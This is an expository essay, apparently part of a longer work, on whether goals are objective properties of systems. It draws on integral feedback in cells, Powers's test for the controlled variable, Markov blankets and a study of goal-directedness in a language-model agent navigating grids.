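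Barkai and Leibler wrote that the cell continuously compares its activity with a reference value. But nothing in the cell needs to represent an activity of 5, because that value results from the rates of the two enzymes. They noted that a cell could change the value over a longer period by making more of one enzyme. V_R would then be something like a dial, though a poor one, because the activity rises without limit as V_R approaches V_B. The variation they discussed was mostly accidental, since bacteria with the same genes can have different amounts of the enzyme and tumble at different rates. Exact adaptation therefore needs an integrator but no dedicated reference signal. Keeping the activity steady also doesn't seem to be the purpose of the swimming, since a bacterium can adapt perfectly where there is no food.

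Synthetic biologists have built controllers with a more convenient dial. In an antithetic controller, two kinds of molecule bind to each other and put each other out of action, one for one. The cell makes the first, Z₁, at a constant rate μ. It makes the second, Z₂, at a rate θy, in proportion to the output y that the controller regulates. Z₁ also drives the output up. Because each binding removes one molecule of each kind, it does not change the difference between them, and

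d(Z₁ − Z₂)/dt = μ − θy.

If this difference settles, the output must equal μ/θ. When μ is 20 molecules a minute and θ is 2 a minute for each unit of output, the output settles at 10. If the output falls to 8, the cell makes 20 molecules of Z₁ a minute but only 16 of Z₂. The surplus of Z₁ grows by 4 a minute and pushes the output back up.

*Regulation strategies for two-output biomolecular networks* describes the binding as a comparison at the molecular level. The accumulated error is the difference between the two amounts, so no single kind of molecule represents it. Doubling μ doubles the output, but doubling both μ and θ leaves it at 10, so neither rate can be determined from the output alone. The same is true of the constant added to both signals in a thermostat.

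Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, built a controller of this kind in living cells. Agrawal, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *In vitro implementation of robust gene regulation*, built a synthetic integral controller outside cells. In *Rapid prototyping and design of cybergenetic single-cell controllers*, a computer simulated the controller's molecules and used light to regulate gene activity in living cells. The experimenters chose three reference values in separate runs, and the average gene activity followed them.

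Growing cells make exact control difficult because they dilute their contents. *Control systems for synthetic biology and a case-study in cell fate reprogramming* (2026) explains that a molecule can store the integral of the error only if it does not decay. Suppose the surplus of Z₁ is 50 molecules and the cell loses 2 per cent of it each minute. One of the 20 molecules made each minute then only replaces this loss, so the output settles at 19/2, or 9.5, instead of 10. One remedy is to make the controller's reactions much faster than the loss.

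Biologists could look for the same arrangement in nature. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), whose wider theory of mind is speculative, predicts that living things hold a set point exactly only by using either a pair of molecules that destroy each other or a single molecule that corrects deviations in one direction. It also predicts that proportional control alone never suffices, though for a constant disturbance this already follows from the algebra. The prediction about molecules is a more specific version of Joslyn's question, and biologists can test it by opening up cells.

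The equations for the bacterium and the antithetic controller are very similar, since V_R and μ are both constant rates that an output-dependent rate has to match, so one could call V_R a reference signal too. The case for μ is stronger because the output is proportional to μ, and researchers can change μ to choose the output they want. The antithetic controller has a reference signal, but its designers put it there.

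## Finding a goal by disturbing the system

Researchers can often find out what an animal controls without locating a reference signal. They disturb some result and see whether the animal compensates. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken retells an early version of this idea, published by the psychologist William James in 1890. Iron filings moving towards a magnet and Romeo moving towards Juliet both seem to be pursuing something, but a card between the filings and the magnet stops the filings, while Romeo finds a way past a wall.

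Putting an obstacle in Romeo's way shows that he is pursuing something, but not exactly what. He might want to be near Juliet, to hear her voice or just to be in her garden. Powers's test for the controlled variable is meant to distinguish such possibilities.

### The steps of the test

Suppose a visitor guesses that something in a house controls the temperature of the living room. From the size of the window and the weather outside, she calculates that opening the window for an hour would cool the room from 20 degrees to 12 if nothing opposed the disturbance. She opens it for an hour, and the room cools only to 19. Something has prevented 7 of the expected 8 degrees of cooling.

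Thick stone walls could have done this by giving off stored heat, so the visitor next looks for an action that opposes the disturbance. She finds that the furnace has been running longer and the extra heat accounts for the 7 degrees. Finally, she checks that the system has to sense the variable to control it. If she wraps the thermostat's sensor in thick insulation, the furnace should stop responding to the open window.

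When a guess fails, the visitor has to revise it. If a hot reading lamp is beside the sensor, the room may cool to 16 degrees while the furnace stays off. Nothing opposes this cooling, so the controlled variable can't be the temperature of the whole room. She might then guess that it is the temperature of the air around the sensor, and test this by blowing cold air at the sensor alone.

It helps to try several kinds of disturbance. A feedforward heater that measures only the outdoor temperature will oppose the effect of a cold night but not that of an open window. The later steps matter too, because a marble in a bowl passes the early ones. After a flick, it ends up closer to its starting point than it would on a flat table. But the slope of the bowl brings it back, and the marble takes no action and has no sensor to cover.

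### Five moving numbers

In *Disturbances*, Marken (1992) described a computer demonstration in which five numbers drift around a screen. Four move to positions the program specifies. The fifth is a control system, which acts to keep its sensed position close to a moving reference position set by the program. Moving the mouse pushes all five numbers in the same direction. While the mouse is still, nobody can tell by watching which number is the control system.

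If the user jerks the mouse, all five numbers jump, but one bounces back to its path. A slow movement doesn't reveal which one, because the user doesn't know where each number was heading and so can't see that one is staying on course. The user can still find it by trying to hold each number at some point on the screen. Four are easy to hold, but the fifth resists, and the user has to move the mouse further and further until there is no room left.

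Marken had written the program, so he already knew that one number was a control system and that it controlled its own position. An investigator studying an animal has to guess whether it is a control system and what it controls.

### Four bars and a measure of control

Subjects in Powers's 1978 experiments used a stick to hold a bar of light steady against a random disturbance. In a harder version, the screen showed four bars side by side, each with its own disturbance. Moving the stick pushed the first and third bars one way and the second and fourth the other. Powers asked each subject to choose one bar and hold it steady.

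The subject could see all four bars, and the stick affected all four, but only the chosen bar stayed where it was. Covering that bar with cardboard ended the subject's control of it, while covering any other bar made no difference.

In MindReadings' *Nature of Control*, Marken gives a simple measure of how well someone controls a variable:

stability = expected variation / observed variation.

The expected variation is how much the variable would have varied if the person had done nothing. A stability of 1 means no control, and a much larger value means control. The investigator does not need to know the reference value, because a bar that someone holds steady an inch from a target varies as little as one held on the target.

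For example, suppose each disturbance alone would give its bar a variance (the average squared distance from its mean position) of 100. A subject cancels four-fifths of the disturbance to the chosen bar, so the hand's movements have a variance of 64 and the bar has a variance of 4. Its stability is 100/4, or 25. The same hand movements are unrelated to the disturbance of a bar the subject ignores, so they accidentally make that bar less steady. Its variance is 100 + 64, or 164, and its stability is 100/164, or about 0.6.

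Powers used a different baseline, which was how much a bar would vary if the hand and the disturbance moved independently. In this example, that is 164 for both bars. The chosen bar varies much less than that, and the ignored bar varies by exactly that amount. On his scale, zero means no control and negative values mean the person is making the variable steadier. Controlled bars typically scored between −4 and −9. Uncontrolled bars scored between −1 and 1 in short runs, but close to 0 in ten-minute runs. Short runs are less reliable because the hand may happen to oppose a disturbance that the person is ignoring.

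These measures can miss a goal that changes over time. In another experiment, Powers asked people to move a single bar up and down in a slow rhythm. At first, the hand and the bar moved alike. When a disturbance was introduced, the hand moved irregularly but the bar kept its rhythm. If the rhythm and the disturbance both had a variance of 100, the bar's stability would be about 1, even though the subject was controlling it well. The investigator therefore has to find out what the rhythm is and measure departures from it. Powers recorded the rhythm before he introduced the disturbance, but he compared the patterns only by eye and admitted that this would not be good enough for serious work.

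### Rats that dodge robbers

A rat that is eating swerves away when another rat tries to take its food. Earlier researchers thought that the rat calculated the angle of its swerve in advance, partly from how long the food would take to eat. Bell (2013), in *Control in living systems*, reports an experiment with Sergio Pellis that tested a simpler idea, that the rat swerves as far as it needs to in order to keep a certain distance between its own nose and the other rat's.

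Seven hungry rats ate beans or banana pellets in a clear cylinder 40 centimetres across, each with a larger or smaller cagemate. Bell analysed about 36 dodges for each rat, frame by frame, treating the robber's movement as the disturbance. The angle through which the robber moved barely correlated with the distance between the noses (−0.06), but it did correlate with the angle of the dodge (0.45). The distance also varied less than the angle of the dodge: its standard deviation averaged 31 per cent of its mean, compared with 41 per cent for the angle.

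One would expect this pattern if the rats were controlling distance, but the evidence is much weaker than in Powers's experiments. A correlation of 0.45 means the robber's movement accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the dodges, whereas Powers's disturbances accounted for nearly all the variation in his subjects' hand movements. In one rat, the two correlations that should have been very different were 0.22 and −0.21. The analysis also includes no estimate of how close the robber would have come if the other rat had stayed still, so there is no expected variation to compare with the observed variation.

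The distance at the end of a dodge also depended on the distance when the robber gave up. If the rat had precisely controlled a fixed distance, there would have been no such dependence. Bell explained it by proposing that the robber's movements had altered the rat's reference distance, which may be true. But if an investigator can explain any change in a variable as a change in its reference value, no result can refute the hypothesis that the animal controls that variable. Powers avoided this problem by measuring his subjects' reference values before he disturbed anything.

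In later experiments, Bell removed the rats' whiskers and, in one group, their eyes as well, and concluded that this kind of control is relatively robust to interference. Rats can judge distance by both touch and sight, so blocking one sense may leave another that is good enough. Control that survives the loss of one sense is therefore not strong evidence against the hypothesis.

### Comparing models of a chase

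Investigators can also build each guess into a computer model and see which model behaves most like the person. *The power law as behavioral illusion* (Marken and Shaffer, 2018) describes using this method to study people trying to intercept toy helicopters. Researchers had commonly assumed that people do this by controlling the vertical acceleration of the object's image in their field of view. The comparison indicated that they control its vertical velocity instead, and the same model later accounted for how people intercept objects in other circumstances. This later success matters because the best of a few models may still be wrong.

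### What passing the test establishes

The test is the best support for the view that goals belong to systems, if that means different observers can agree on what the goals are. Two investigators who disturb the same variable in the same way should measure about the same stability and find the same reference state, without consulting a designer or even asking the subject. Powers counted at least 16 features of his four-bar display that a person could control, such as the position of one bar or the difference in height between two. The equipment allowed any of them, so the subject chose which to control, and an investigator could discover that choice by experiment.

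But several related variables may pass the test together. Suppose the subject keeps the first and fourth bars level with each other instead of holding one of them still. If the stick moves the first bar up by h, it moves the fourth bar down by h, so their positions are d₁ + h and d₄ − h, where d₁ and d₄ are the disturbances. The bars are level when

h = (d₄ − d₁)/2,

and both are then at (d₁ + d₄)/2. For example, if the disturbances are 6 and −2, the subject moves the stick to −4 and both bars end up at 2.

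If each disturbance has a variance of 100, each bar now has a variance of 50. An investigator who guessed that the subject was holding the first bar still would measure a stability of 100/50, or 2, and might report weak control. Covering the first bar would appear to confirm this, because the subject could no longer keep the bars level. The investigator could find the mistake by covering the fourth bar, which should make no difference if the subject is controlling only the first. Measuring the difference between the bars would also reveal it, because the disturbances alone would give that difference a variance of 200, but the subject keeps it close to zero.

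The mistake is harder to notice when two variables nearly always change together. In an example from Marken's *Just Following Instructions*, a person looking at two discs on a screen seems to be controlling the size of the target disc as long as the surrounding disc stays the same size. When the surrounding disc varies, it becomes clear that the person is controlling the relation between the two. Similarly, if a torpedo steers by the sound of a ship's engines, the direction of the ship and the direction of the sound both pass the test until someone tows a noisy decoy away from the ship.

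Passing the test does not establish that a system has a reference signal. A flush tank passes every step, although it has no reference signal. If someone scoops water out of the tank, the valve opens and the level recovers. If someone holds the float up, the valve stays shut and the level no longer recovers. Powers wrote that we observe natural reference signals only indirectly, as preferred states of a system's inputs.

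Fitting a model to someone's behaviour does not remove this limitation. Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017) fitted models with an adjustable reference value to twenty adults' tracking movements to see whether the models could show stability over time and differences between individuals. Even a model that shows both might describe a reference state rather than a signal in the brain.

The test can also miss a reference signal that exists. In the house with the weak furnace and the thermostat set to 35 degrees, the furnace is already running at full power when a window opens, so the room cools by the full predicted amount.

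### The dispute over speed and curvature

People slow down on tight bends when they draw or walk. Researchers often find that speed is roughly proportional to the cube root of the bend's radius, so speed doubles when the radius is eight times as large. Many think this relationship, called the one-third power law, is evidence of how the brain or muscles produce movement. In 2017 Marken and Shaffer argued that it is a statistical artefact and an example of Powers's behavioural illusion, in which a property of the task is mistaken for a property of the organism.

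Their argument begins with the formula for the curvature of a path, which is one divided by the radius. If x and y give a moving point's position, with one dot for velocity and two for acceleration, then

1/R = D/V³, where D = |ẋÿ − ẍẏ|.

Rearranging this gives

V = R^(1/3) × D^(1/3).

Marken and Shaffer concluded that the exponent of one-third follows mathematically from how speed and curvature are defined. Researchers compare speed with curvature but leave out D, so the exponent they measure differs from one-third only if D is correlated with curvature.

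Zago and colleagues replied that the equation is an identity, because D itself depends on speed and curvature. It is true of every curved movement, whether or not the movement follows the power law. This can be checked by comparing two movements that each pass through a tight bend with a radius of 1 and a gentle bend with a radius of 8:

| Movement | Speed on the tight bend | D on the tight bend | Speed on the gentle bend | D on the gentle bend |
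|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| One-third power law | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The equation holds for both movements, so it cannot explain why people tend to move the second way. D stays constant in the second movement, but saying so only restates the power law.

Marken and Shaffer replied that their algebra is correct and that regression, the statistical method they used, does not require D and curvature to be independent. Both points are true but do not answer the objection. They also said that the exponent depends on the nature of the trajectory, not on what produced it. But a trajectory in this sense includes the speed at each point, which is what needed explaining. They also confirmed Zago and colleagues' observation that planetary orbits do not follow the law, although the same equation applies to planets.

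They also reported a new experiment, in which people used a mouse to move a cursor in an ellipse while a computer disturbed the cursor. In a typical trial, the cursor's speed followed the power law with an exponent of 0.3. The exponent for the mouse was 0.05, and the law fitted its movements very poorly. Since the equation applies equally to the mouse, the result counts against the claim that the mathematics produces the law, but it supports the narrower claim that a regularity in what people control need not appear in the actions they use to control it. An investigator who had only the cursor's path could not work out how the hand had moved.

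Researchers still disagree about where the law comes from. *Biological kinematics*, a review by Fraser, Di Luca and Cook (2025), lists three kinds of explanation: the nervous system may plan movements that way, the muscles and joints may smooth them, or the law may be a statistical illusion, as Marken and Shaffer hold. Fraser and colleagues also examined a different kind of artefact. They simulated a point moving round an ellipse at constant speed, for which the true exponent is zero, but got an exponent of about one-third when they analysed it with a filter commonly used to remove noise.

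With a different filter, the false one-third disappeared, although the result was still not exactly zero. When Fraser and colleagues applied the better method to data from 14 people tracing ellipses, they again found an exponent of about one-third. So the law seems to hold for ellipses, but some earlier reports of it may be products of the analysis. The law may also not apply to all movements. In *Spatiomotor dynamics of hand movements during the drawing of memory guided trajectories*, Tyler (2025) found that a steeper curve, which levels off at a constant speed on gentle bends, fits complex drawings better.

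A regularity can be real without being a goal. In *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, the arm had to follow a reference point moving round an ellipse at constant speed. It did this well when the point moved slowly, but at the highest speed it could not keep up, and its movement followed the power law with an exponent of about one-third. The law appeared only because the arm was failing to reach its goal of constant speed, but an onlooker might have concluded that the arm was aiming for the power law.

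In people, the law might be connected to something they perceive. Marken and Shaffer discuss a 1992 experiment by Viviani and Stucchi, who showed people a spot moving along ellipses and scribbles and asked them to adjust its motion until the speed looked uniform. The adjustment changed the exponent, and people set it close to 0.33. Marken and Shaffer suggest that the participants may have been controlling their perception of D, keeping it constant. The test for the controlled variable could refute this hypothesis, unlike the claim that the law is an artefact. They acknowledge that people might instead be controlling a closely related quantity, such as a function of the ratio of speed to curvature. To decide between the two, an experimenter would need a disturbance that changes one but not the other.

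## Who chooses the boundary, the variables and the level of detail?

Every account of goals so far starts from a system that someone has already marked off. An attractor is a set of states, and a reference signal lies inside a control system, so someone has to decide what counts as a state and where the control system ends. An experiment can show whether a person is holding one bar still or keeping two bars level, but only after someone has decided to measure the bars. The need for these choices is the strongest remaining argument that goals depend on an observer, because it applies even if experiments settle everything else.

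Ashby wanted a wholly objective method for studying behaviour, but he accepted that the experimenter chooses the variables. In *Design for a Brain*, he defined a system as "any arbitrarily selected set of variables", meaning the experimenter's list rather than the real machine. A pendulum has a position, a velocity, a temperature, a chemical composition and a surface film of moisture, and nobody can study everything about it.

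Ashby held that only some lists of variables give consistent results, and that experimenters have to discover which. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he imagined an experimenter who records only the angle of a 40-centimetre pendulum, every quarter of a second. If the pendulum is released at 30 degrees, the next two readings are 10 and −24 degrees. But if it is released at 10 degrees, the next reading is 3, so the same angle has led to two different results. Adding the mass of the bob to the list does not help, but adding the angular velocity does, because the pendulum was moving when it passed 10 degrees in the first run and was at rest there in the second.

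Ashby's test for a list of variables was whether their present values always determine what follows. Suppose an experimenter has five dials connected to a machine he cannot see, which consists of two independent pendulums and a lamp. Four dials show the angle and momentum of each pendulum, and the fifth shows the brightness of the lamp. The experimenter will find that exactly three lists pass the test: the first pendulum's two variables, the second's two, and all four together. Ashby called a list that passes a natural system.

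The test greatly limits the observer's freedom but does not remove it. All three lists pass, and the test does not favour one pendulum over the pair. Somebody also had to choose which five dials to connect to the panel.

### A goal that disappears

In the earlier example, a driver stays 50 metres behind a lorry. An investigator who records only the car's position finds that neither its position nor its speed settles at any value. If the investigator also records the lorry's position, the distance between the two keeps returning to 50 metres.

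Moving the boundary can hide the goal again. If the investigator treats the two vehicles as one object, the lorry's braking is no longer a disturbance, because it comes from inside the system. The pair then looks like one long vehicle that speeds up and slows down. Recording less detail can also hide the goal. An investigator who rounds positions to the nearest kilometre will usually find both vehicles in the same place, and cannot tell whether the car is following the lorry or being towed by it.

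Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is true of all agency, meaning a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They say that anyone who attributes agency relies on a reference frame that includes a boundary, a set of causal variables, and standards for what counts as pursuing a goal and as adapting. In an example they borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person's stick may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity. They call such choices arbitrary, which would be too strong if something other than an observer could make them. There are three main proposals for what that could be.

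### Letting the sensors choose the variable

Powers's theory implies that a system's own sensors determine which variable it controls. An experimenter could check this by disturbing a thermostat in three places. Opening a window cools the air, and the furnace brings the room back to about 20 degrees. Warming the sensor by hand shuts off the furnace, so the sensor returns to 20 degrees while the rest of the room gets colder. Adding a small voltage to the wire from the sensor shifts the temperature of both the room and the sensor. Only the voltage that reaches the comparing circuit returns to its old value in all three cases, whatever the experimenter hoped to find.

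This is a good answer, but the variable it identifies is a voltage, which corresponds to 20 degrees as long as nobody interferes with the sensor or the wire. In an animal, it is also harder to say where sensing ends. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, quote Anderson's argument that there is always a cause closer to the brain than the world next to the retina, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. Powers could reply that sensing ends at the comparison, and that an animal has as many controlled variables as it has comparisons. But then investigators have to find the comparisons, which they have rarely managed to do.

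### Letting interventions draw the boundary

Causal experiments can give a reason to draw the boundary round the car and not round both vehicles. If someone slows the lorry, the car slows too, but the lorry drives on if a headwind slows the car. With a tow rope between them, each would affect the other. If an experimenter made the car's accelerator half as effective, the car's driver would press it harder to keep the gap at 50 metres, while the lorry's driver would carry on as before. In 2023, Kenton and colleagues used this kind of change to identify agents, which they described as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects.

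However, as Abel and colleagues point out, Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that the result depends on which variables the causal model includes. For example, an experimenter who leaves the lorry out of the model cannot discover that the car responds to it.

*When is an action caused from within?* (2019) traces the causes of actions in simulated animats like the ones Albantakis studied. It treats a predefined set of elements as the agent, but concedes that investigators cannot always define an agent's borders in advance, and suggests using integrated information to find them. In Albantakis's more integrated animat, the boundary found this way excludes the sensors and motors. Few people would say that an animal's eyes and muscles belong to its environment, so a definite causal boundary can differ from the one people have in mind when they ask where an agent ends.

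### Markov blankets

Other researchers look for the boundary in statistics. In 1988, the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket as a tool for reasoning about probabilities. It is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, in the sense that anyone who knows the blanket's values learns nothing more about the inside from the outside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

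Bruineberg and colleagues explain this with a burglar alarm that either movement or a power surge can set off. A burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause the movement, and a neighbour called Gloria telephones if she hears the alarm. The blanket of "movement" contains its direct causes (the burglar and the cat), its direct effect (the alarm) and the other direct cause of that effect (the surge). The surge is included because, once the alarm has gone off, ruling out a surge makes movement more likely. Gloria's call is outside the blanket because it adds no information about movement for someone who already knows whether the alarm went off.

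The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a larger role in the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that treats self-organising systems as minimising, roughly, the mismatch between what they sense and what a model of their surroundings would predict. In 2013 he simulated a "soup" of interacting particles, recorded which ones affected which, took the eight most densely connected as the inside, and worked out their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the eight like a cell membrane, although nobody had specified a boundary there.

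Bruineberg and colleagues reply that Friston had made several choices as the modeller. He fixed the number eight beforehand, and counted electrochemical influences but ignored the mechanical forces in the same simulation. A different threshold for what counts as an influence would have changed the network. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries, and argue that the usefulness of Pearl blankets is not evidence that Friston blankets exist.

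Their best example is the knee-jerk reflex. Either a doctor's hammer or the patient's own motor command can activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If the motor command is inside the system, the hammer belongs to the patient's blanket because both act directly on the same neurons, and the power surge belonged to the blanket of "movement" for the same reason. A modeller can remove the hammer from the blanket by adding the stretching of the tendon as a step between hammer and neurons, but then whether the hammer is part of the patient's boundary depends on how many steps the modeller includes.

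Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, answers that both kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings, just as the number 1 has a next number among the whole numbers but not among the real numbers. This may be true, but the dispute is about whether the mathematics picks out the edge of an organism. His more relevant reply is that scientific models are useful fictions, and that researchers can test models of a boundary against evidence and improve them. If their models converged, the boundary would be independent of observers in the agreement sense. But blankets were originally attractive because they seemed to set the boundary without a modeller, which a modelling tool cannot do.

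*On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) argues that accusing the free energy principle of confusing map and territory is itself a fallacy, because the principle is a model of things that model their environments. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) argues for a range of readings over a sharp division. One is that a blanket usefully approximates an actual boundary, such as a cell's. This seems reasonable for cells, but only because biologists can find the membrane by other means and check the blanket against it.

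Blankets may also be too common to tell us much about where an agent ends. Replying to critics who thought that some interesting systems lack them, *One person's modus ponens* (2022) maintains that essentially all systems have blankets once the number of variables is large enough. That would also make the free energy principle very general. There is some doubt about what counts as a blanket, since *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) found that two published conditions for one are independent of each other.

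### A mouse, some cheese and a score

Once an investigator has chosen a boundary and variables, the system's behaviour may fit one goal better than another. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to calculate how much better, based on Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. A utility function assigns a value to each possible outcome. They define a system's choices as goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict those choices by assuming the system optimises that function.

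MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. Real mice make mistakes, so the hypothesis that the mouse is pursuing the cheese must allow for different levels of skill. For each level of success, they therefore consider the most random behaviour that would achieve it, which here means moving towards the cheese with some fixed probability.

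If the actual mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the hypothetical mouse that best predicts it does so too. The score is the average logarithm of the probability this hypothesis gives to the mouse's moves, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its failures are just as systematic. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a minus sign could mark such cases.

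Two investigators who use the same variables and know how the mouse behaves will calculate the same score. But the score depends heavily on the variables. If an investigator ignores the cheese and considers only goals about ending up on the left or the right, a mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0, because it goes left half the time. Yet anything that always acts predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, so a low score does not prove that there is no goal.

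They also tested simulated agents that had to reach a goal region on a grid while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the score for reaching it fell, because it became easier to reach by luck. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the region, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the one it had been given.

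### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, see this as a general problem. The mouse's goal might be to eat this piece of cheese, to eat any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It might or might not want cream cheese, or cheese it could eat only later. Someone can always add another condition to an investigator's description and ask which of the two goals the mouse really has.

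Experiments can answer many such questions, for example by offering the mouse cream cheese. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) explains how similar goals can lead to different behaviour. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon goes on practice runs, and someone who also wants to avoid injury lengthens those runs gradually. Some finer distinctions will always be untested, but the same is true of other measurements. A ruler marked in millimetres doesn't give a table's length to a hundredth of a millimetre, and we don't conclude that the length depends on the observer.

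A harder possibility is that a mouse has no settled disposition towards a cheese it has never encountered, so there would be nothing yet to discover. Its goal would then be indefinite, like the edge of a cloud, although the mouse can still definitely prefer cheese to chalk.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the result depends on the formal model. In one of their cases, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves, so trying to get there looks exactly like wandering about. The same happens in a grid with no cheese, where MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every possible behaviour a score of zero. This is a limitation of the experiment, and it does not show that the mouse has no goal or that the observer decides what the goal is. Mild weather hides what a thermostat does in the same way. Opening a window in winter would reveal it, just as putting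 cheese in the grid would make the mouse's goal detectable.

In another case, two mice race for the cheese, and each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The measure's causal diagrams do not allow such loops, and in models that do, the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem, but a quantity can be too hard to calculate without being a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

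Looking inside the system may not avoid these difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard tested this by training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained other programs to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned, and these did no better than chance. Their explanation is that many different sets of weights can implement the same goal. The experiment is good evidence that raw weights can be very hard to interpret, but not that there was no fact about which task each network had learned. The experimenters knew the answer and could have checked it by giving each network examples of both tasks.

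### Judging an agent by its own map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) respond to such objections by using the agent's picture of its situation as well as the investigator's. They asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to find its way to a goal square on grids with walls. They also trained a small network to decode what the model represented at each position from its internal activity. The decoded maps were about 70 to 75 per cent accurate, showing roughly where the agent and the goal were but only vaguely where the walls were.

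On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves on the real grid were the best moves on its decoded map. Someone who knew only the real grid might have concluded that the model was not pursuing the goal, when it may have been pursuing it with a bad map. The model's mistake is similar to that of Taylor's prospector, who digs for gold where there is none.

The evidence for this interpretation is suggestive but incomplete. Two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid, so some matches could be coincidences. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded maps. When the researchers altered the activity in a single layer where they had read the map, the model's behaviour did not change, so it is unclear whether the map guides its moves. The researchers also chose the categories, such as "wall" and "goal", that the map could contain.

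But the researchers' choices did not determine what they found. In one set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them passed a key that had no use. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, although nobody had instructed it to.

### Why velocity is relative but not a matter of opinion

A car's velocity depends on the reference point. A car following a lorry may be travelling at 60 miles an hour relative to the road and zero relative to the lorry. Choosing a reference point only selects which of these facts to report, whereas naming a ship creates the fact of what it is called.

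The choice of variables in the lorry example is like the choice of what to measure velocity from. The gap keeps returning to 50 metres and the car's position does not, whichever an investigator records. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes only a relation between a system and a modelling framework. They are right that it is a relation, so the measure is not independent of observers in the description sense. But velocity is also a relation, and physicists measure it objectively. Investigators who state their boundary and variables can likewise agree on the result and correct one another's mistakes.

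The comparison has limits. Velocities in different frames are connected by a simple rule:

velocity relative to road = velocity relative to lorry + lorry's velocity relative to road.

There is no general rule for converting a goal found with one set of variables into a goal found with another. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically. An investigator who knows the positions of both vehicles can calculate the gap between them, but one who knows only the car's position cannot.

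Their frames also include a standard for deciding which goals are meaningful. They point out that one can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat with a fixed output as having the goal of producing that output. Deciding whether these count as goals is more like deciding how tall someone must be to count as tall than like choosing what to measure velocity from. The height cutoff partly determines who is tall, but it doesn't change anyone's height. Similarly, saying that a broken thermostat has a goal doesn't make it respond when someone opens a window.
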